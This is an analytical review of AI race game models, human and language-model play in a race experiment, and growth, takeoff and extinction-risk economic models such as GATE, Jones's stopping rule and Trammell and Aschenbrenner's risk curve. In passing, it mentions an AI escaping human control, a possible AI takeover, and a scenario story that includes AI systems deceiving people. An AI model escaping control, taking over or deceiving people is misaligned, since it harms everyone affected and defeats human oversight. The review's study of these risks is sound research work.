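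The payoff formula adds to the apparent excess of caution. It assigns no risk of a setback to a conditional team that meets an unsafe rival, even though that team plays UNSAFE from the second round on. Without inspections, the conditional policy therefore beats constant unsafe play once p is above 25 percent, although the teams would be better off unsafe up to 50 percent. If conditional teams ran the same risk as other teams that play UNSAFE, both limits would be 50 percent, and there would be no case for encouraging risk in a long race without inspections.

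### What if some teams have more rivals than others?

Han and colleagues assume that any team can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places teams in networks, where each team competes with and copies only its neighbours. A square grid, where every team has four neighbours, hardly changed the results. Unsafe play in short races fell considerably in networks where a few hubs have many rivals and most teams have few, though part of the harmful range remained.

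The likely reason is that many others copy a hub, which changes what the hub earns from them. With a speed of 1.5 and a p of 50 percent, an unsafe hub earns 0.75 from each safe neighbour, but only 0.375 once that neighbour has copied it. A safe hub earns 0.50 from each safe neighbour. An unsafe hub therefore loses its advantage as its neighbours copy it, while a safe hub keeps a high income, which makes others want to imitate it.

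Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some teams permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, converting the best-connected teams made many others safe, and converting less connected teams added little. In long races, converting only the best-connected team out of 1,000 was usually enough to make all the others safe. This happened even where the teams would have benefited more from taking risks, so the measure can also suppress useful innovation.

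Hubs, the teams with many rivals, matter because they add up the winnings from many separate races. Their benefit almost vanishes when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each team's income by its number of rivals. A company that sells AI in dozens of markets also collects winnings from many races, but laboratories chasing one prize are all in the same race. For those laboratories, the benefit of hubs may not be a good reason for a regulator to concentrate on the few largest developers.

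### How do people play?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a short version online. Of the 471 participants they recruited through Prolific, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant ran a company. A SAFE choice moved it one step and an UNSAFE choice 1.5 steps. If both players chose SAFE, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose UNSAFE, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points.

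Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose all their points. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players could see both companies' progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

The table gives the expected total payoffs in a race of average length, followed by predicted and actual play. The prediction comes from the evolutionary model with strong copying of success, as reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). The actual rates leave out the first round.

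| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Predicted share of unsafe choices | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Actual share of unsafe choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |

People did not play as the model predicts. Under the model, almost everyone switches to safe play at some risk of disaster between 60 and 90 percent, but participants behaved the same at both levels. At 90 percent they still chose UNSAFE more than half the time, although two players who always did so would expect 7 points instead of 59. At 10 percent they were more careful than they needed to be, since choosing UNSAFE was slightly better for both players.

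Fernández Domingos and Han can fit the model to these results only by making imitation very weak and random experimentation frequent. The fitted model reproduces the small difference between treatments, but a population that hardly responds to payoffs will produce middling rates under any strategic theory.

The researchers had registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Participants did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how often they chose UNSAFE.

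The higher rate at 10 percent risk is harder to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added this treatment after seeing the first results, and about 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent risk treatment and 43 percent in the 90 percent risk treatment. The difference in rates is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

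The findings about rivals and race position are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the registered hypotheses had failed. Most clearly, people respond to what their rival has just done. When participants had played SAFE in one round, their odds of choosing UNSAFE in the next were 1.9 times as high if their rival had played UNSAFE. In another regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the ratio is 1.3 and could be due to chance. That regression may understate the effect, because strangers matched at random become alike mainly by reacting to each other.

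The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just played SAFE, being one step further behind raised the odds of an UNSAFE choice by about a third. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the regression omits the participant's first move. After a participant had just played UNSAFE, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose UNSAFE again. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimate a single effect of position across all situations, they find no sign that players take more risks when behind.

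Part of the difficulty is that playing unsafely helps players get ahead, so habitually reckless players will often be in the lead. This can hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. An experiment could separate the effect of being behind from habitual recklessness by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

### How do language models play?

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 percent for Gemini-3-Flash to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite in between. Human participants chose UNSAFE 56 percent of the time.

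Five of the models have published rates for each level of maximum risk, covering whole races.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models respond to risk in the direction theory predicts, but much less sharply. Claude Opus 5 comes closest to a sudden switch, choosing UNSAFE almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. It chose UNSAFE 33 percent of the time on average, which implies that it was also mostly safe at 60 percent risk, where the evolutionary model predicts nearly constant unsafe play. GPT-5.4-nano matches the human average and hardly reacts to the level of risk, but the resemblance is superficial because people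 respond to their rival's last move, which does little to predict what GPT-5.4-nano will do.

Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. The human participants produced all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Some of this gap arises because the human sample contains 340 different people, whereas each model played 60 times from the same instructions, which is closer to having one person play 60 times.

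In the five models tested for this, replacing the most cautious description of the company's executive in those instructions with the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. A developer's instructions could therefore matter far more than the rules of the race. In races of three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model shows the steady rise we would expect from Han and colleagues' formula, though the payoffs per round also change with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

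A model may also choose a move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. This is a good reason to be cautious about language models in such games, but we can't infer from it how well Claude Opus 5 understood this one. Most of the seven are small, cheap versions of their makers' models, so their results are also a poor guide to the most capable systems.

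### Does it matter who suffers the disaster?

In both experiments, a reckless winner could ruin only itself. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts defended treating the risk as private in their 2019 research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. They argued that a failure to stop climate change hurts every country, whereas the winner of an AI race gains an advantage over the others and so bears more of the risk itself. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still describes the risks of AI development as more individualised. But this argument is mostly about who gains. A product recall or a lawsuit falls mainly on the company responsible, while an AI that escapes human control would also harm the company that came second.

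Han and colleagues tested a shared setback in *To regulate or not* by making the safe team lose its earnings too when an unsafe rival fails. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because a safe team that has lost the race has almost no earnings left to lose. They conclude that their results are robust, but their test leaves out any harm beyond lost earnings, which is most of the harm in a catastrophe.

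Adding such harm to the short race changes the result. Suppose that a setback also does a team as much harm as the prize is worth, and that unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast. Unsafe play is then bad for the teams whenever p is above 11 percent. Safe play wins once p exceeds 33 percent if only the unsafe teams suffer this harm, but p must exceed 47 percent if the safe rival suffers it too. Sharing the harm widens the range in which harmful play spreads, because a safe team no longer escapes the consequences of its rival's risks. Tan's result that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on rivals is a more extreme case of this.

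Imitation also may not teach teams to avoid a disaster that can happen only once. In the evolutionary model, safe play spreads because teams see reckless ones fail and copy the survivors. Developers can learn this way from data leaks and faulty products, but not from a catastrophe that destroys all of them. Until that catastrophe happens, the reckless teams look like the successful ones.

The private risk in the human experiment gives players a reason to lose on purpose. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player facing a rival who always chooses UNSAFE can play SAFE once and UNSAFE afterward. That player finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and keeps about 17 points, compared with an expected 7 from a tie. This is why the theory predicts cautious openings at 90 percent. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's points, finishing second would earn less than 2 points on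 average, and two players who always chose UNSAFE would be in equilibrium even at that level of risk.

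## Why does catastrophe never happen in many AI growth and takeoff models?

In most race models, the prize is a number that the modeller picks. Growth and takeoff models explain in much more detail where the prize could come from and how soon it could arrive, but in many of them nothing can destroy it. One example is GATE, a model of AI and the world economy that the research group Epoch AI released in March 2025. The paper *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's equations, so we can check what the model contains.

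### One turn of GATE's loop

The loop starts with spending on chips and research. At the default settings, explained in Epoch AI's documentation for the model, a dollar of hardware performs 10^18 calculations a year in 2025. Buying a lot of hardware quickly costs extra because chip factories take years to build. Expanding the world's computing power by 50 percent a year costs 3.75 times the hardware's normal price, and expanding it by 100 percent a year costs 10 times that price. Research makes chips and software more efficient, but with diminishing returns. Doubling annual hardware research spending from $100 billion to $200 billion raises the growth of chip efficiency only from 27.5 to about 30 percent a year.

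GATE combines the resources available for AI into a single measure, "effective compute", which is the stock of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of software. Part of it goes into training AI systems and the rest into running them. The largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 calculations. The share of tasks that AI can do begins to rise at roughly 3 × 10^30, and each further tenfold increase in training automates about another sixth of the tasks, until AI can do every task in the economy at about 3 × 10^36. Letting a system run for longer can replace some of the training.

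The computing power used for running AI supplies "digital workers", who produce output together with humans and ordinary capital. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of labour in one holds back the whole economy. Suppose that AI can do a share f of all tasks, that digital workers are unlimited and that ordinary capital stays the same. At the default settings, output then grows by a factor of

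- 1/(1 − f) if displaced workers can't switch to other tasks
- 1/(1 − f)^1.65 if they all move to the tasks that AI can't do.

Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 or 3.1, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by 10 or 45, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the extra output from automation pays for more chips, research and ordinary capital, which raise output again. In the early results released with the model, economic growth during automation reaches 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year.

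### Who makes the decisions?

A single planner makes every decision in GATE. Each year it divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides computing power between training and use. It maximises the sum over all future years of

e^(−(β − g)t) × u(c), where u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η).

Here c is consumption per worker, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5 percent a year) and g is population growth (0.25 percent a year). The parameter η (1.45) determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

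The equations update seven quantities over time: labour, ordinary capital, computing power, chip efficiency, software efficiency, the largest training run and total effective compute. None of them measures how much people know about making AI safe. The only physical danger in the equations is the heat that computers give off, which limits usable computing power but harms no one.

The planner therefore has no safety reason to limit spending on AI. At the default settings, it immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI considers this unrealistic and attributes such results to other simplifications, such as the assumption that AI can replace workers without robots or other equipment. But including the risk of disaster in the model might also reduce the planner's spending.

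GATE's optional settings don't introduce danger either. One makes the planner uncertain about how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, but not about whether AI is safe. Another represents companies' failure to capture the full benefit of their research, which makes AI development too slow, whereas the hazard externality in race models makes it too fast. Users can also simulate a cap on large training runs, but in the basic model a cap can only leave the planner worse off, because it removes options and prevents no harm. GATE can therefore be used to estimate the losses from a cap, but not any benefit from preventing a disaster.

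Erdil and colleagues list seven groups of limitations in GATE, but the list doesn't include the absence of disaster. GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, the supply of training data, the creation of new kinds of work and competition between AI companies. It reduces all progress in AI to effective compute and assumes that displaced workers either change tasks instantly or never do. It also omits some bottlenecks, such as laws that reserve certain jobs for humans. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one planner can't show how market concentration affects companies' decisions to hold back or hurry new capabilities.

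### Two takeoff models

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked only how long AI will take to go from readily doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to readily doing all of them. In his model, more effective compute lets AI do more tasks, including tasks in chip and software research, which in turn speeds up the growth of effective compute. Spending on AI follows paths that the user sets, so nobody in the model decides whether to continue. GATE uses Davidson's idea of measuring the gap in compute between the start of large-scale automation and its completion.

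Davidson's model, with its original settings, predicted AI capable of all cognitive tasks in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating his model with newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models AI research at a leading company in three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding. In the second, it learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers, a skill the group calls research taste. The company then has a "superhuman AI researcher" that makes its human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

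The third stage can take months or stall until the company gets more computing power. It usually goes fast if each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. In the fastest cases, research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

The first version of the model used the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete to estimate when coding would be fully automated. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

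In November the group brought its forecast dates much closer, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Until then even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given only a 50 percent chance that one would arrive before 2029.

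In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30 percent chance that AI would go from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would do so within three years. With his settings, the model gave 26 and 43 percent. He raised both figures partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also presents a takeoff model, with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Its median date for AI doing more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at the rates of early 2026. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Like the AI Futures Model, it projects how fast AI research speeds up and does not include catastrophe, so its worst possible outcome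 is slow progress.

### What would make a disaster possible?

To represent a disaster, a model needs a hazard rate that depends on AI's capability or on the speed of development, and an end state after which output stops. Two more parts would connect the disaster to the questions studied with race models: a variable for safety knowledge, so that delay can make AI safer, and several decision-makers, so that competition can affect the risk. Gan's race model has all four parts, while the three models here have none of them.

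| | GATE | Davidson's model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | missing | missing | missing |
| Hazard that depends on capability or speed | missing | missing | missing |
| End state after which output stops | missing; output continues after full automation | missing; AI ends up able to do all cognitive tasks | missing; AI approaches the limits of intelligence |
| Several decision-makers | missing; one planner | missing; spending follows set paths | missing; one leading company |

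GATE already has variables that could determine a hazard. A state hazard could depend on the size of the largest training run, and a step hazard on how fast that run grows. The planner would then count consumption at a future date only if no disaster had happened by then. Each date's term in the sum the planner maximises would be multiplied by e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard up to that date.

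The planner would also need to know how good it is to be alive. In GATE's formula, u(c) is zero when consumption is 1 and can never exceed 1/(η − 1), or about 2.2. If disaster also counts as zero, the risk the planner would accept depends on the unit of money. Suppose each worker consumes $25,000 a year. With consumption measured in dollars, that amount provides 99 percent of the highest possible utility, so the planner would accept at most a 1 percent risk of disaster in exchange for unlimited consumption. With consumption measured in tens of thousands of dollars, it provides only 34 percent, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 66 percent.

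The unit does not affect the planner's choices in GATE as it stands, because the planner only compares levels of consumption. Anyone who added a disaster to the model would have to decide how much survival is worth, rather than let the choice of unit determine it.

### Are there good reasons to leave disaster out?

One possible reason is that researchers built these models to answer narrower questions. Davidson wanted to know how long a transition would take, and Epoch AI describes GATE's results as forecasts conditional on its assumptions. We can read such a forecast as the path that AI and the economy would follow if nothing went wrong. This reading works well if the danger doesn't affect anyone's decisions, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, even the pace of development depends on the hazard.

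In their forecast for 2027, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. That assumption may be wrong if enough people become afraid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The AI Futures Model can't be used to estimate how likely companies or governments are to respond to such warnings, because it has no actors who can respond.

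Simplicity is a better reason for leaving out rivals than for leaving out disaster. Erdil and colleagues chose a single planner to keep GATE manageable and to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. A computer solves the model by adjusting about 800 numbers, five decisions a year for about 160 years, until it can no longer improve the planner's result. With two rivals there would be no single result to improve, so the computer would have to find a Nash equilibrium. Adding a risk of disaster doesn't require a second decision-maker, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model shows.

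There are no data on AI catastrophes, so any hazard rate would be partly a guess, but so are other numbers in these models. Epoch AI's range for the training needed to automate every task runs from 10^33 to 10^41 calculations, a factor of 100 million. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Leaving the hazard out has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is also a guess. A badly chosen hazard rate could outweigh everything else in the results, which is a reason to make it an optional setting, as Epoch AI did with doubts about automation.

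Modellers can also judge the risk separately, as several members of the AI Futures Project did in a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They wrote a "race" ending and then a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises. A story can include political decisions and deception by AI systems, which are hard to put into equations, but it doesn't give a rule for how much faster development changes the danger. When the group moved its forecast to 2027, its model produced new dates but no new probability of disaster.

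## What changes when a growth model includes disaster but no rival?

Several economists have added an extinction hazard to growth models with a single planner, who can stop using AI, adopt it slowly or pay to make it safer.

### When should a planner stop?

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, gives the simplest case. AI makes consumption per person grow at rate g for as long as society uses it, and each year of use carries a hazard rate δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Jones treats all the growth and danger as happening at once, so the planner only has to choose the T that maximises

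e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and death counts as zero.

Another year of use costs δ × u(c), because it puts everything at risk with probability δ. It also adds gc to consumption, which is worth gc × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit. The planner stops when the cost equals the gain, or

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. Anyone adding a disaster to GATE would need this number.

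Suppose g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, so the planner stops when the ratio reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and the ratio rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. The ratio therefore goes from 6 to 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, during which the planner accepts a 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent, chance of extinction.

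The answer changes a lot with risk aversion, γ, which works like η in GATE. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling. On a scale where a year of life today is worth 6, it can never be worth more than 7, however much people consume. The ratio reaches 10 after 4.5 years if γ is 2, when consumption has risen by 57 percent, and after 2.4 years if γ is 3.

The table applies the same rule to other hazard rates.

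| Hazard per year of use | Years of use, γ = 1 | Disaster probability, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 | Disaster probability, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below today's ratio of 6, so the planner never starts using AI. Jones admits he made up the hazard rates of 1 and 2 percent, and the choice between them determines whether the planner uses AI for decades or not at all. A safer technology can also raise the probability of disaster, because the planner uses it for longer. The planner still gains from the lower hazard, since it could have kept the old stopping date.

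### What if AI also makes people live longer?

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble. Society can adopt AI and face an immediate chance of extinction, or do without it and keep growing at 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest probability of extinction the planner would accept.

| | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
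|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When utility has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies little risk. With γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, so the planner would accept a risk of up to one in seven if the economy would not otherwise grow. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

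The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. Jones supposes that AI cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner discounts the future at 1 percent a year plus the death rate, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 50 times its yearly value at the old death rate and 67 times at the new one. That increase alone would justify a 25 percent risk of extinction.

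A planner who cares more about the future accepts less risk of disaster in exchange for wealth but more in exchange for longer lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that later generations count for much more, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 and infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not change the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. Part of the 91 percent comes from population growth, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In a variant with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

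These large numbers depend on the choice being now or never. If slower development could deliver the same medicine at less risk, the planner would want to wait. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still fall.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which Gan cites alongside Jones's paper, Nick Bostrom considers that delay from the point of view of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He finds that even a high probability of disaster is often worth accepting, and under many assumptions he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. As a simplified example, suppose people have a 1 percent chance of dying in any year and nearly all the benefit comes after success. A year's pause is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance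 of success from, say, 80 percent to more than 80.8 percent.

### How much should a society pay for safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive whatever the planner does and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

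In the main case of Jones's March 2025 version, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be removed. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averages 8.1 percent of GDP, though it is zero in a third of the simulations. Jones counts only people alive today in these calculations.

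Spending 15.8 percent of GDP is inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. It would cost each person about $134,000 over ten years, but the resulting 0.33 percentage point reduction in risk is worth only about $33,000. The discrepancy arises because the formula compares a share of ten years' income with a life valued in single years of income. With both in the same unit, the best level of spending in the main case is zero. It would be 15.8 percent of GDP if the risk were 10 percent, and 8.3 percent if the risk were 5 percent.

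Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If they are right, his case for heavy spending still holds after the correction. If the risk is 1 percent, the case holds only if the model also counts future generations. In one variant, Jones counts as many future people as there are people alive now, and optimal spending in the corrected model is then about 5 percent of GDP. All these results also depend on how much spending reduces the risk, for which Jones has no data.

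### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

Jones's planner stops using AI because richer people value their lives more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same fact to argue for faster growth. In their model, technology, A, sets the highest possible consumption, and the planner chooses what share of it, x, people actually consume. The rest pays for safety, either directly or through bans on dangerous products. The hazard rate is

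δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, β is greater than 1, and α is positive but smaller than β.

With the values in the main example, α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people consume as much as they can. But if they keep consumption where it was and put all the extra output from the better technology into safety, x halves and the hazard falls by half.

A poor society consumes everything, and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner starts to give up consumption. Giving up 1 percent of it costs utility in proportion to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, and lowers the hazard by β percent. If V is the value of civilisation's future, the two sides balance when

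hazard = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

If γ is greater than 1, V approaches a limit, so the hazard falls as consumption grows. With γ = 1.5, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough to keep its cumulative total finite, so disaster is certain in the long run.

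In the main example, the risk that humanity destroys itself is about 0.1 percent a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. The chance that humanity never destroys itself is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips ten years of the dangerous period. A gradual acceleration can help in a second way, because the planner expects a more valuable future and may start protecting it sooner.

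The benefit takes a long time to appear. In the same example, the jump raises the probability of disaster over the next 25 years by about half a percentage point, because the world reaches the most dangerous technology sooner. Stagnation at today's hazard would eventually be fatal, but the chance of survival would stay above 65 percent for about 400 years. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades could accept the model and still prefer to slow down.

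### When does speed make things worse?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result holds only if safety measures speed up along with everything else. They give a counterexample in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where t is time and the divisor represents safety measures that improve at a pace independent of A. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and disaster is certain.

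AI may resemble this counterexample more than the main model. Safety also improves at its own pace in Fudenberg and Koh's race. The same is true in Gan's main case, as long as labs don't change their safety spending. Much of the disagreement about speed between race models and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model therefore comes from this assumption about learning, and would remain even if one planner controlled every developer.

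Speed can also increase the danger of the steps themselves, if ten experiments in one year are more dangerous than ten spread over ten years. Suppose that a certain range of technology takes 100 years to cross at today's speed. State hazard is 0.1 percent a year, while step hazard is 0.025 percent a year at today's speed and rises with the square of speed. If v is speed relative to today's, the cumulative hazard is

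0.1/v + 0.025v.

| Speed | Disaster probability |
|---|---|
| Half of today's | 19% |
| Today's | 12% |
| Twice today's | 10% |
| Four times today's | 12% |
| Eight times today's | 19% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised their paper around the start of 2026, and they now conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the revision and concludes that slowing down usually increases the danger. This overstates the result, because slowing down lowers the risk whenever growth is above the safest rate, as it is at eight times today's speed in the table.

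*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, also lets the extinction hazard depend on consumption. They find that a person weighing growth against extinction would put substantial resources into AI safety and would sometimes prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. In their analysis too, the hazard can follow a Kuznets curve, unless a lack of coordination prevents it.

Wealth may also grow too slowly to reduce the risk from AI much. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year, it takes 14 years to quadruple, which halves the hazard that the planner tolerates under the rule with γ = 1.5. Over a two-year takeoff, consumption would rise by 22 percent and the tolerated hazard would fall by only about a tenth. Expecting to be richer could make the planner more careful beforehand, but only if it foresaw the takeoff.

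### Adopting slowly while learning

In the models so far, the planners know how dangerous the technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society doesn't know, but learns over time while deciding how many sectors of the economy should adopt the technology.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 20 percent chance that a new technology is harmful. If it is, there is a 50 percent chance each year that the harm is discovered, and a sector that has already adopted the technology can't undo the damage. The chance of discovering harm in the first year is therefore 10 percent. A sector gains from adopting now instead of waiting a year only if the damage would be less than 10 times its yearly gain from the technology.

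Each year without harm makes disaster seem less likely, so more sectors can adopt. The limit on the damage a sector could do rises from 10 times the yearly gain to 18 after one quiet year, 34 after two and 66 after three. Sectors where mistakes do little damage adopt first, and the most dangerous ones wait. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that the best path of adoption is gradual and typically speeds up over time.

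They also find that a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption, if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. If productivity in the example rises by 50 percent within the year and potential damage rises with it, the first limit falls from 10 to 6.7 times the current yearly gain. This is because adopting the technology now brings its current, modest benefit but exposes society to damage from the more powerful version that follows.

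Firms adopt the technology too fast when they don't pay for all the damage. A firm that pays for a quarter of the damage would adopt it in the first year even if the total damage were 40 times the yearly gain. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally can't achieve the best outcome, since a tax high enough to keep the technology out of dangerous sectors may also keep it out of harmless ones. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular sectors.

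Slow adoption works in this model because society can learn from using the technology before the damage becomes too great. This reasoning applies to a technology whose failures show up in one sector while others can still delay adopting it, but not to one whose first failure could kill everyone.

### When nobody can be overtaken

In these models, the probability of disaster depends on the preferences of a single decision-maker. In Jones's first model, it falls from 33 to 4 percent when γ rises from 1 to 2, but no merger, treaty or new competitor could change it. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest to including competition, since the firms in their model ignore the damage they do to others, but those firms aren't racing for a prize.

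Splitting Jones's planner in two shows how much a rival can matter. Suppose two countries have logarithmic utility and each uses its own AI. Each benefits only from its own growth, but either country's AI can kill the people of both. Growth is again 10 percent a year, and each country's AI adds a hazard of 1 percent for every year of use. Neither country can reduce the danger from the other, so each follows the same rule as before and uses AI for 40 years. The cumulative hazard from both AIs is 0.8, which gives a 55 percent probability of disaster.

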